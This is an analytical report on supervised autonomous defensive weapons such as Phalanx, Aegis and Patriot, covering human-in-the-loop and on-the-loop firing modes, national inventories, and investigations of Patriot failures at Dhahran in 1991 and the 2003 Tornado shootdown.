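# Operational safety records of supervised autonomous defensive systems

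## How a supervised autonomous defensive system decides to fire

A supervised autonomous defensive system is a weapon that can select and fire at incoming missiles, rockets, shells and aircraft by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. The best-known examples are American: Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence; Aegis, the combat system that links radars and missiles aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers; and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. Active protection systems similarly defend individual armoured vehicles. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all, under defined conditions, select and engage a target without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a brief from the American advocacy group ARI.

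CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic air attack. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE turned reports from scattered radars into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one. The operators then gave the order to engage. Later weapons could take that last step themselves, and their several decades of service should provide some evidence of how safely they do it.

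### Who gives the order

Writers on these weapons classify them by the person's role in firing. When a person is in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the engagement. When a person is on the loop, the weapon fires unless the person stops it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) adds the case of a person out of the loop, where the weapon selects and engages targets and nobody can watch it and call it off. Its example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives on one when it finds a target.

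These labels don't indicate how sophisticated a weapon is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that an armed land mine has no person in or on the loop, although its trigger is a simple mechanical switch. An advanced missile system may still need a human order to fire.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a weapon's setting, which its crew can change. One example is the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates the sensors and weapons of ships that lack Aegis. According to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system either displays a recommendation to engage to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons. With the same radar picture and threat, a person is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Patriot also has both modes.

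It is harder to establish who uses which mode, and when. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found too little public information for a detailed comparison. It assumed that close-in weapon systems normally run with a person on the loop, and reported that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. An automatic setting may also have other safeguards. In FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a US Navy training slide, fire control may be set to automatic track and engage "at command discretion", but operators must still take further steps before any gun or missile can fire. Investigators therefore need to establish which mode was in use before treating an accident as evidence about automatic fire.

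Sources differ on where to draw the line between the modes. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, say that a person is "on the loop" even when the program picks the target and the person must approve the attack, which SIPRI would call "in the loop". They reason that the operator merely reacts to the machine's choice, and that at machine speed the required approval can become a time-limited veto. This is a serious concern about the quality of approval in semi-automatic mode, but using one label for both modes would hide whether a person ordered the shot or merely did not stop it. Official language does not settle the matter. The US definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised ones, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous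 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means.

### From radar echo to kill assessment

*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) divides air defence into three functions: detect, control and engage. In practice the sequence has more steps, and errors can occur at each one.

A radar sends out signals and picks up the echoes. Software joins successive echoes from one object into a track, with a position, a course and a speed. The system then judges what kind of object the track represents, a step called track classification. SIPRI found that air defence systems generally classify tracks by two simple criteria, trajectory and velocity. Many missile defence systems also use IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which a friendly aircraft identifies itself. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as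 friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

If several threats are in the air, the software ranks them. A close-in weapon system usually targets the most imminent one. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, calculates where each rocket will land and may recommend ignoring those that threaten nothing of value. After the weapon fires, its sensors check the result to determine whether it needs to fire again.

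With enough time, a person can take part in nearly all of this. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a training text for US sailors, describes a hypothetical case aboard a guided missile cruiser. A receiver picks up radar emissions from the direction of a hostile country, and its computer matches them to a type of attack aircraft. The search radar finds a faint echo on the same bearing. The officer on watch informs the captain and keeps tracking for some minutes. When the aircraft's radar stops searching and locks onto a single target, a sign of imminent launch, the officer concludes from the rules of engagement that the aircraft has hostile intent, selects a missile and authorises its release. The computer supplies the predicted intercept point.

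### Phalanx, the simple case

Phalanx carries out the same sequence from one mount, which holds a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun. The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021), lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions Phalanx performs autonomously. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the search radar picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and the software starts a track, the tracking radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles.

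Between detection and firing, the software applies three tests:

- Is the object getting closer? The software discards anything outbound.
- Given its heading and speed, could it hit the ship?
- Does its speed fall between a set minimum and maximum? The operator can adjust both limits.

None of these tests identifies the target, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass all three just as a missile would. Phalanx does not use IFF, which SIPRI notes is uncommon on close-in weapon systems generally. Protecting friendly aircraft therefore depends on pilots staying clear, the crew keeping the gun out of automatic mode, or flight-path data. SIPRI reports that forces generally feed their deployed air defence systems the routes of civilian and friendly military aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

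Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing stream of projectiles. The computer compares the two and moves the gun to close the gap, a method called closed-loop spotting. NavWeaps reports that the third round is usually on target, but gives no test data. The rounds contain no explosive. They set off the warhead or damage the missile's body so badly that the airflow tears it apart. The software registers a kill when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The gun then turns to the next threat. It can process up to six at a time.

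| Step | What Phalanx does in automatic mode | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Searches | Choose standby, manual or automatic mode; set the speed limits |
| Detection and tracking | Starts a track at about 10 nautical miles | Compare the track with the ship's other sensors |
| Classification and ranking | Applies the three tests and assigns a priority | Take the gun out of automatic mode |
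| Identity check | None | Identify the aircraft by other means, if time allows |
| Fire | Opens fire at about 2 nautical miles | Order it to stop |
| Assessment | Looks for disappearance or break-up, then goes to the next target | Stop any further engagement |

A person gives the fire order in manual mode. In automatic mode, the person has the most influence before anything appears on the radar.

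### Fixed rules, for the most part

The three tests are typical of supervised autonomous defensive systems. According to SIPRI, automatic air defence has worked on the same principle since the Second World War, although radars and fire control have improved greatly. Engineers write the target criteria in advance, and the weapon cannot learn new ones once it is in service. SIPRI reported in 2017 that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experimental research, and in 2021 Bode and Watts still listed it under potential future systems.

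Those statements are now dated. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes AI functions such as automatic target recognition as routine on drones in Ukraine. There is little evidence that the older defensive systems have gained similar functions. The U.S. Navy's fact file lists an electro-optical sensor on the current version of Phalanx, Block 1B. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from a Navy weapons laboratory, covers links with Aegis, a land-based version, a missile-firing version and use of the mount for lasers. Neither source mentions machine learning, but armed forces publish little about target-selection software, so newer versions could still use it.

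Whether a system uses fixed rules or a trained classifier affects how far past experience carries over. If a fixed rule causes an error, engineers can in principle find and change it. A trained classifier might also stop learning once installed, but SIPRI warns that people have trouble understanding how such software gets from input to output. Years of acceptable service under speed and heading rules would be little evidence of how a classifier handles an object unlike anything in its training data.

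### The time available

Navies automated the decision to fire because the time for it was running out. NavWeaps dates the alarm to October 1967, when Soviet-designed missiles launched from small Egyptian craft sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Fleet air defence had until then concerned itself with manned aircraft. A small missile flying just above the water gave much less warning, and a simple calculation shows how much less:

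time available = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / speed

The defender must hit the missile before it comes closer than the minimum intercept range, because wreckage from a closer hit may still strike the ship. Suppose the ship's sensors first detect a missile at 6 km and the minimum intercept range is 1 km. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers the 5 km between in about 17 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes less than 6 seconds. The table adds two longer detection ranges. All the figures are illustrative and assume an intercept by 1 km.

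| First detection | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 17 s | 5.6 s |
| 18.5 km (10 nautical miles) | 58 s | 19 s |
| 25 km | 80 s | 27 s |

The last row is close to a physical limit for a ship defending itself with its own radar, because radar does not reach far past the horizon. The usual approximation for its range in kilometres is 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. For an antenna 15 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the range is about 25 km. Real planning figures are of the same order. A U.S. Navy budget document for 2018 gives less than 30 seconds between the first chance to detect a supersonic sea-skimming missile and its impact. The training text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it.

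The operator cannot use all of that time to think. The radar needs several echoes to form a track, the gun has to turn, and a Phalanx round, fired at about 1,100 metres per second, takes nearly a second to cover a kilometre. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice a warning, read it, judge it and press a key, the first row of the table leaves about 7 seconds for everything else against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the operator is already too late. A second missile a few seconds behind the first leaves even less time, because one gun must deal with them in turn.

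The same arithmetic limits the case for automatic fire. An aircraft detected at 200 km and flying at 250 metres per second takes 12 minutes to come within 20 km. The crew may be confused or badly informed, but lack of time is no reason to leave them out of the decision. Ousborne (1993), writing on ship self-defence at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, wanted more automation to shorten reaction times and better means for commanders to direct and monitor the fight under complex rules of engagement. These aims are compatible when there are minutes to spare but conflict when only seconds remain.

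Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that a supervisor may be unable to intervene before an inappropriate engagement takes place, and can then only stop the system from continuing. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. At that rate, if an operator took two seconds (an illustrative figure) to recognise a mistake and stop the gun, it would already have fired 150 rounds. On-the-loop supervision is therefore much better at limiting a run of errors than at preventing the first one.

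### Two ways to be wrong

A false engagement is firing at something that is not a valid target, whether or not the weapon hits it. A missed threat is a real attack that the system did not engage, including when the crew had not switched it on. With the same sensors and information, a setting that makes one less likely tends to make the other more likely.

Phalanx's minimum speed setting cannot separate every threat from every friendly aircraft, because a dangerous object and a harmless one can fly at the same speed. Suppose a crew sets the minimum at 200 metres per second. The gun will not fire on helicopters, but it also will not fire on an explosive drone flying at 50. If the crew lowers the minimum to 40 to catch the drone, a friendly helicopter approaching at 70 also passes the speed test. A missing reply to an IFF signal is similarly ambiguous. A system that treats it as hostile will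 sooner or later fire on a friend with a dead transponder, but waiting for more evidence gives a real attacker more time.

The mode switch is the crudest of these settings. NavWeaps describes one failure to fire and one mistaken firing. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was in standby and did not engage. In 1991, the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett*, in what the site calls automatic target acquisition mode, fired on decoy material released by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and four rounds hit the battleship.

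How readily a system should fire depends on how much harm a wrongful engagement or a missed threat would do, and that varies by location. SIPRI notes that the shipboard Phalanx can also engage fast attack craft, whereas the land-based version engages only incoming projectiles. It attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of wrongful engagements and collateral damage on land.

The trade-off has exceptions. Better information, for instance from a second sensor or an accurate list of friendly flights, can reduce both false engagements and missed threats. A false engagement can also cause a missed threat by using up ammunition. At its full rate of fire, a Phalanx empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds, and reloading the earliest version could take from 10 to 30 minutes.

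## Inventories: which systems are deployed, where and since when

Published counts of the countries that own at least one supervised autonomous defensive system range from 30 to 89. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, above all whether they included systems with only a semi-automatic mode. Some of the designs still in service date from the 1970s.

### Why one count has 30 countries and another 89

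The lower figure comes from Scharre and Horowitz. Their 2015 paper has an appendix of selected weapons that can run with a person on the loop, compiled from manufacturers' pages, official fact sheets and the defence press. They also name 30 countries that "employ or have in development" at least one such weapon. In their conclusion, they write that at least thirty nations operate them, which is more than the list supports. South Africa, for example, seems to be on the list only as the maker of LEDS-150, a vehicle protection system that did not yet have a customer.

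The list is also incomplete, which is consistent with its "at least" wording. Italy is missing, although Italian industry has built an automatic ship gun called DARDO since the 1970s. Turkey is also missing, although other researchers name it as a Phalanx operator.

The higher figure comes from the SIPRI survey used in the previous section, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). Its dataset, built from open sources, includes 56 air defence systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 89 countries had one or more of these systems and that 63 had deployed more than one type. They call all of the systems "automatic" in the text, but the caption of the map reads "automatic" or "semi-automatic". The caption is the better guide, since the oldest model they found still in use, the Soviet S-75 Dvina missile system from 1957, does not appear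 in their separate table of air defence systems with autonomous engagement.

That table has only 19 entries, including an American laser then under development and a French gun with no users. A country whose only air defence system needs human approval for every shot would therefore count towards the 89 but not the 30.

The number of countries counted also depends on which weapons are included. Scharre and Horowitz list six air defence systems but omit the Swiss Skyguard GDF-005, an anti-aircraft gun system. Boulanin and Verbruggen give it 35 users, more than Scharre and Horowitz's whole list has. If those users are all countries, at least 35 countries have had a weapon with an automatic firing mode. The full total is hard to determine because their table gives the number of users for each system without naming them, and many countries use several systems.

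Scharre and Horowitz's count is smaller even though it includes active protection systems for vehicles. The SIPRI researchers counted those separately and found 10 countries that had developed or acquired them. The two years between the publications explain little of the difference. The figure of 30 is a low estimate of how many countries could let a weapon fire without approval, and 89 is the answer to a wider question.

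### The catalogue of 28 systems

*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. It gives more detail on each system than their companion report, *Meaning-less Human Control*. The catalogue's contents page lists 27 systems, and the overview in the report adds Iron Dome. Each entry covers the system's history, users, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Entries also include figures for response time and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once, where Watts and Bode could find them.

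The figure of 60 states covers only the systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue and, unlike the two earlier figures, is not an attempt at a world total. Bode and Watts say they chose systems to cover short-range, area and ballistic missile defence, to represent the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and to include the types involved in three airliner disasters. They left out vehicle protection systems, and they included weapons whose operators normally stay in the loop. The catalogue cites a soldier's description of a "man in the loop" for the British Rapier missile, and it has almost nothing on automation for the Swedish BAMSE. Inclusion in the catalogue therefore does not prove that a system has an automatic mode.

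Another weakness is that much of the information comes from manufacturers, who have reason to advertise speed and automation. Bode and Watts warn that many capabilities are secret and that "autonomous" can mean only that a launcher works without a connection to the wider air defence network. They also could not establish the crews' rules of engagement for these weapons.

The catalogue uses response time as a rough indicator of how much a system does by itself, but this measure does not distinguish the modes of human control well. It gives 6 seconds for Rapier and the same for the French Crotale NG, whose operator it places on the loop. Rapier's figure may refer to its automatic radar-guided option. Even so, a short response time alone cannot show whether a person approved the shot.

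### Systems, service dates and operators

The table combines the three inventories and adds well-known dates for Iron Dome and for Patriot's wars. Where an entry has two dates, the inventories differ. "None listed" means only that the inventories record no combat use.

| Class | System and maker's country | In service | Known operators | Documented modes | Combat use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship guns and missiles | Phalanx (US) | 1980 | 22 to 25, including the US, UK, Japan and Australia | Manual and automatic | Gulf War, 1991; land version in Iraq from 2005 |
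| | Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | By 1988 | Netherlands, Belgium, Chile, Portugal, Qatar, South Korea, UAE; UK until 2015 | Automatic; manual against surface craft | Dutch ships carried it in the Gulf War |
| | AK-630 (Soviet Union, now Russia) | 1976; AK-630M 1979 | 19, including Russia, China, India, Croatia and Vietnam | Automatic; crew can aim it from an optical post | None listed |
| | Type 730 (China) | 2003 | China, Pakistan | Little public detail | None listed |
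| | SeaRAM (US, Germany) | 2008 or 2014 | US, Japan | Automatic | None listed |
| Area air defence | Aegis (US) | 1983 | US, Japan, Spain, South Korea, Norway, Australia | Several; full automatic kept for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles | Persian Gulf, 1988 |
| | Patriot (US) | 1984 or 2002 | 14, including the US, Germany, Israel, Japan and Saudi Arabia | Semi-automatic and automatic | Gulf War, 1991; Iraq, 2003; Ukraine from 2023 |
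| Short-range air defence on land | Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | 2003 or 2012 | At least 10, including Russia, Syria, Algeria and the UAE | Automatic mode advertised | Syria, Libya, Ukraine |
| Rocket and mortar defence | Iron Dome (Israel) | 2011 | Israel | In or on the loop, depending on the threat | Rockets from Gaza, from 2011 |
| | MANTIS (Germany) | 2011 or 2012 | Germany | Automatic once the crew activates it | None listed |
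| Vehicle protection | Drozd (Soviet Union) | 1978 or 1983 | Russia and others | Automatic once switched on | None listed for this model |
| | Arena (Russia) | 1993 | Russia | Automatic once switched on | None listed for this model |
| | Trophy (Israel) | 2007 or 2009 | Israel; later the US | Automatic once switched on | Gaza, 2014 |
| Fixed sentry guns | SGR-A1 (South Korea) | 2006, since retired | South Korea | Disputed | Trial deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan |
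| | Sentry Tech (Israel) | 2007 | Israel | Operator fires | Gaza border; no shots listed |
| | Super aEgis II (South Korea) | 2010 | Reportedly Qatar and the UAE | In, on or out of the loop | None listed |

Some of the conflicting dates refer to different events. According to Watts and Bode, the US Navy put SeaRAM, a missile-firing system related to Phalanx, on its Littoral Combat Ships in 2008 and on destroyers in 2014. The other two inventories each give one of those years. Scharre and Horowitz date Patriot to 2002, but that is probably the date of a later version, since Patriot was used in combat in 1991. They also date Goalkeeper to the early 1990s, but the Royal Navy operated it from 1988.

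Operator counts are no more reliable, even for Phalanx, the best-documented weapon. SIPRI's researchers count 22 users, and Scharre and Horowitz count 25 navies. A manufacturer's leaflet cited in the catalogue gives a total of 24 states, but the catalogue names 18. Counts for the AK-630 vary more, from five named countries in one inventory to 19 users in another. Lists made from press reports and marketing material tend to miss second-hand sales and retirements, and few of the sources distinguish countries that bought a weapon from those that still use it.

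Ship guns are the most widespread class. Bode and Watts cite an estimate of 2,000 shipborne close-in weapon systems in more than 45 states. Manufacturers had produced over 850 Phalanx mounts by 2017 and sold 63 Goalkeepers by 2018. Most of the rest must therefore be other types, and many of them are probably AK-630s and their Chinese derivatives.

Chinese systems are the hardest to describe. The Type 730, a seven-barrelled 30 mm gun, is on most of the Chinese navy's front-line destroyers and frigates and has a land version called the LD-2000. Watts and Bode found little on how either selects targets and assumed that the gun resembles its foreign counterparts. The Chinese navy also uses a near-copy of the AK-630. China has had the longer-range HQ-9 missile system since about 1997 and has exported it to Algeria, Morocco, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

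Vehicle protection differs from the other classes because the crew has no semi-automatic mode to fall back on. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models, of which seven were in use, three under development, six complete but never bought, and one retired. All 17, they write, carry out the whole sequence without human approval. (They meant to include only systems that physically hit the incoming weapon, yet their table contains Russia's Shtora, which jams a missile's guidance.)

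These systems have no approval step because no person can approve a shot in the time available. According to a US congressional research report, a system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, while one that needs half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. The crew can only switch the system on and off. The danger to soldiers and civilians near the vehicle was one reason the US Army had fielded none of these systems by 2017.

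### Sentry guns

A robotic sentry gun is a fixed or vehicle-mounted turret that watches an area with cameras and can aim at what it detects. Much of its technology resembles that of a close-in weapon system, but its target is usually a person. Scharre and Horowitz say the supervised systems they count target missiles, rockets and aircraft, not people, and they discuss sentry guns only in a footnote.

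That boundary is not quite exact, because the Russian state arms exporter advertises the AK-630M-2, an upgraded ship gun, as able to kill exposed enemy troops on shore. However, a crew can direct the gun at shore targets from an optical post, and the inventories include no example of its automatic mode selecting people.

Sources disagree more sharply about the SGR-A1, which Samsung built for South Korea. Some report that it has a mode in which it fires under human supervision, and others that a person must authorise every shot. Scharre and Horowitz record the conflict without resolving it. Boulanin and Verbruggen favour the second account. They write that both the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech alert an operator, who takes control, can question or warn the target through the turret's audio equipment, and then decides whether to shoot. Yet their table of sentry weapons "with autonomous engagement"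 includes both guns, which suggests the opposite.

Sources also disagree on where the SGR-A1 has been deployed. According to the SIPRI researchers, South Korea never fielded it in the Demilitarized Zone on the border with North Korea, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, and instead tested it in Iraq and Afghanistan. But an article they cite, from the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in 2010, is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". Guns posted just outside the zone might explain both accounts, but the inventories do not confirm this.

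The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. The turret can still run with a person on the loop or with nobody supervising. According to the company, all its customers have chosen to keep a person in the loop.

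An unsupervised mode on the Super aEgis II would have serious consequences. The turret can detect a human-sized target at 3 km by day, but Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that such guns rely chiefly on heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. There is no published experience of its automatic mode in service, so this inventory lists the capability without a safety record.

### Changes since the inventories

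The catalogue's information ends in January 2021. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, cheap attack drones have changed the purpose of air defence. Older systems had already struggled against such drones. Watts and Bode cite media reports that drones destroyed up to nine Pantsir-S1s in Libya in May 2020 alone, and Russia was developing a version of the Pantsir better suited to small, slow targets.

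Pantsir may also be an exception to the rule that these weapons run on fixed criteria. Russian media reported in 2018 that the air force had tested a control system with "elements of Artificial Intelligence" for Pantsir and the longer-range S-400. In 2020 they reported that front-line Pantsirs had received the system. The software reportedly assesses the location and danger of each target and selects a tactic to repel the attack. The 2020 report relied on unnamed military sources, and neither report shows that a trained classifier determines what counts as a target.

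The published counts omit two newer operators. Ukraine has used Patriot since 2023, and the US Army, which had no active protection systems on its vehicles in 2017, has since fitted Trophy to some of its Abrams tanks.

Lasers have moved from trials into service. The only laser in the 2017 table was an American truck-mounted demonstrator with a range of 1.5 km. At the end of 2025, the Israeli armed forces received Iron Beam, a laser that complements Iron Dome against rockets, mortar shells and drones. A laser changes the cost of a shot and doesn't need reloading. It is seldom clear from reports of a delivery whether the crew is in or on the loop.

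The same uncertainty applies to the gun turrets that Ukrainian companies have built against drones. The best known is Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that its developers said in 2025 could find, track and aim at attack drones with very little human involvement. It belongs in the same category as Phalanx if crews let it fire without approval, although it may use trained software instead of fixed rules, but it is an aiming aid if a soldier confirms each target. Publicity material cannot establish which practice is normal, and a turret used both ways would need an entry for each mode.

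### What a service date leaves out

Phalanx has been in service for 46 years, but not always in automatic mode. A crew can leave the gun in standby, as the crew of USS *Stark* did. The service date therefore doesn't show how many hours a gun has spent in automatic mode, and none of the three inventories gives that figure for any system.

The little public information available suggests that owners of the same weapon use it differently. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx acquire their own targets but that a human must authorise weapons release (quoted in Bode and Watts). His statement could mean that a sailor approves each engagement, or only that someone authorises the switch to automatic mode. If a sailor approves each engagement, British Phalanx guns would never have fired automatically,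 even though every list of operators includes Britain.

MANTIS, a set of up to six 35 mm guns, has a similar two-stage arrangement. The German armed forces ordered it to protect bases in Afghanistan from rockets and mortars. The crew first assesses the air situation and decides whether to activate the system, which then engages targets without further approval. The years since delivery therefore include any days when the system was inactive.

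A single service date can also cover several versions of a weapon. The US Navy has used at least three main versions of Phalanx, with changes to the radar, the fire control software and the range of targets. A modernisation programme that began in 2012 gave Goalkeeper new algorithms for detecting targets and timing shots. Experience with the 1980s software is some evidence of how safe the basic design is, but it does not show that code written thirty years later is safe.

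How long a crew leaves the system in automatic mode at a time also matters. Bode and Watts, crediting the lawyer Maya Brehm, note that the surroundings may change after a crew switches a weapon on, and that the weapon may engage several targets before a person next intervenes. Ten minutes in automatic mode during a missile attack, with friendly aircraft warned away, is a different test from ten hours beside a busy air route. Using a system's history as evidence of safety would require knowing how often each situation arose, which navies and armies do not publish with their service dates.

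## Investigations of Patriot errors, 1991 to the present

Armed forces rarely publish how long they leave a weapon in automatic mode, but British and American investigators have published much about Patriot's errors. Their reports cover a missed threat in 1991 that killed 28 soldiers and three friendly-fire incidents in 2003 that killed three airmen. There is good evidence of which mode Patriot was in for only one of the four incidents, the loss of a US Navy F/A-18, and accounts of the mode conflict even in that case.

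### Patriot's two modes

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley writes that Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the 2003 incidents.

Hawley regards the semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous air defence missile, and the automatic mode as a departure from it. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard was authorised to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. That made sense at the edge of space in a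 nuclear war, where a missed warhead would be catastrophic and there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous and many belong to friendly aircraft.

Hawley's criticism of the automatic mode doesn't depend on the Safeguard story, which rests on one engineer's remark. He calls the mode mostly all-or-none because operators can switch it on or off but have few ways to influence its choices while it runs. The Army's early studies suggested that the mode's rules handled unusual or ambiguous situations too unreliably for use against aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode, but kept it because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergency.

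During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scuds, short-range ballistic missiles, approached too fast for an operator to work through each engagement.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit assigned to protect the nearby air base, did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

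After Patriot's radar first detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the object would be when the radar next looked. It then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that point. Finding the object there confirmed it as a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the software discarded the real echo and had nothing to track.

The prediction required the time in seconds, but the clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits and cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The error therefore grew with running time:

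clock error = running time × 2⁻²⁰

shift of the range gate = speed of the missile × clock error

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the clock error was 0.3433 seconds. The first three columns below are GAO's figures. The last column is based on Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, which implies a gate about 275 metres wide.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
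|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

At a shift of 50 per cent, the missile is at the edge of the gate and Patriot can no longer track it. A battery would reach that point after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100. (The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.)

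The rounding error led to the failure only because an improvement to the software was incomplete. Skeel pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels. For pulses a second apart, about a millionth of a second would remain. But programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate time conversion. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

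The Army's Patriot project office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their batteries. American commanders had declined to use such recorders for fear that they would shut the system down. The office confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, and they never calculated how long a battery could run before it failed. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

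Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock, so the crew could have prevented the failure if someone had told them to restart every few hours. Once the Scud was in the air, the choice of mode would have made little difference, because neither the software nor the operator had a usable track. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Dhahran to argue that studies of military accidents pay too little attention to how armed forces buy and develop software. The GAO chronology supports that reading. Engineers had designed Patriot to move around Europe and run for a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf it stayed at one site for days and faced a much faster target.

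The failure at Dhahran did little to reduce the Army's confidence in Patriot. The project manager credited the system with success against 70 per cent of the Scuds, although GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents behind this claim did not support it. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent about automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced crews' training and experience. He warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

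### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the coalition deployed up to 62 Patriot fire units. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened their assigned areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights overhead.

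One of those aircraft was ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in a Patriot battery's software. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and their IFF interrogation got no reply. They launched in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen.

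The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence, but neither source explains the gap. The difference matters because a trained crew could check a track's speed and call a neighbouring unit in a minute, but might not be able to in ten seconds.

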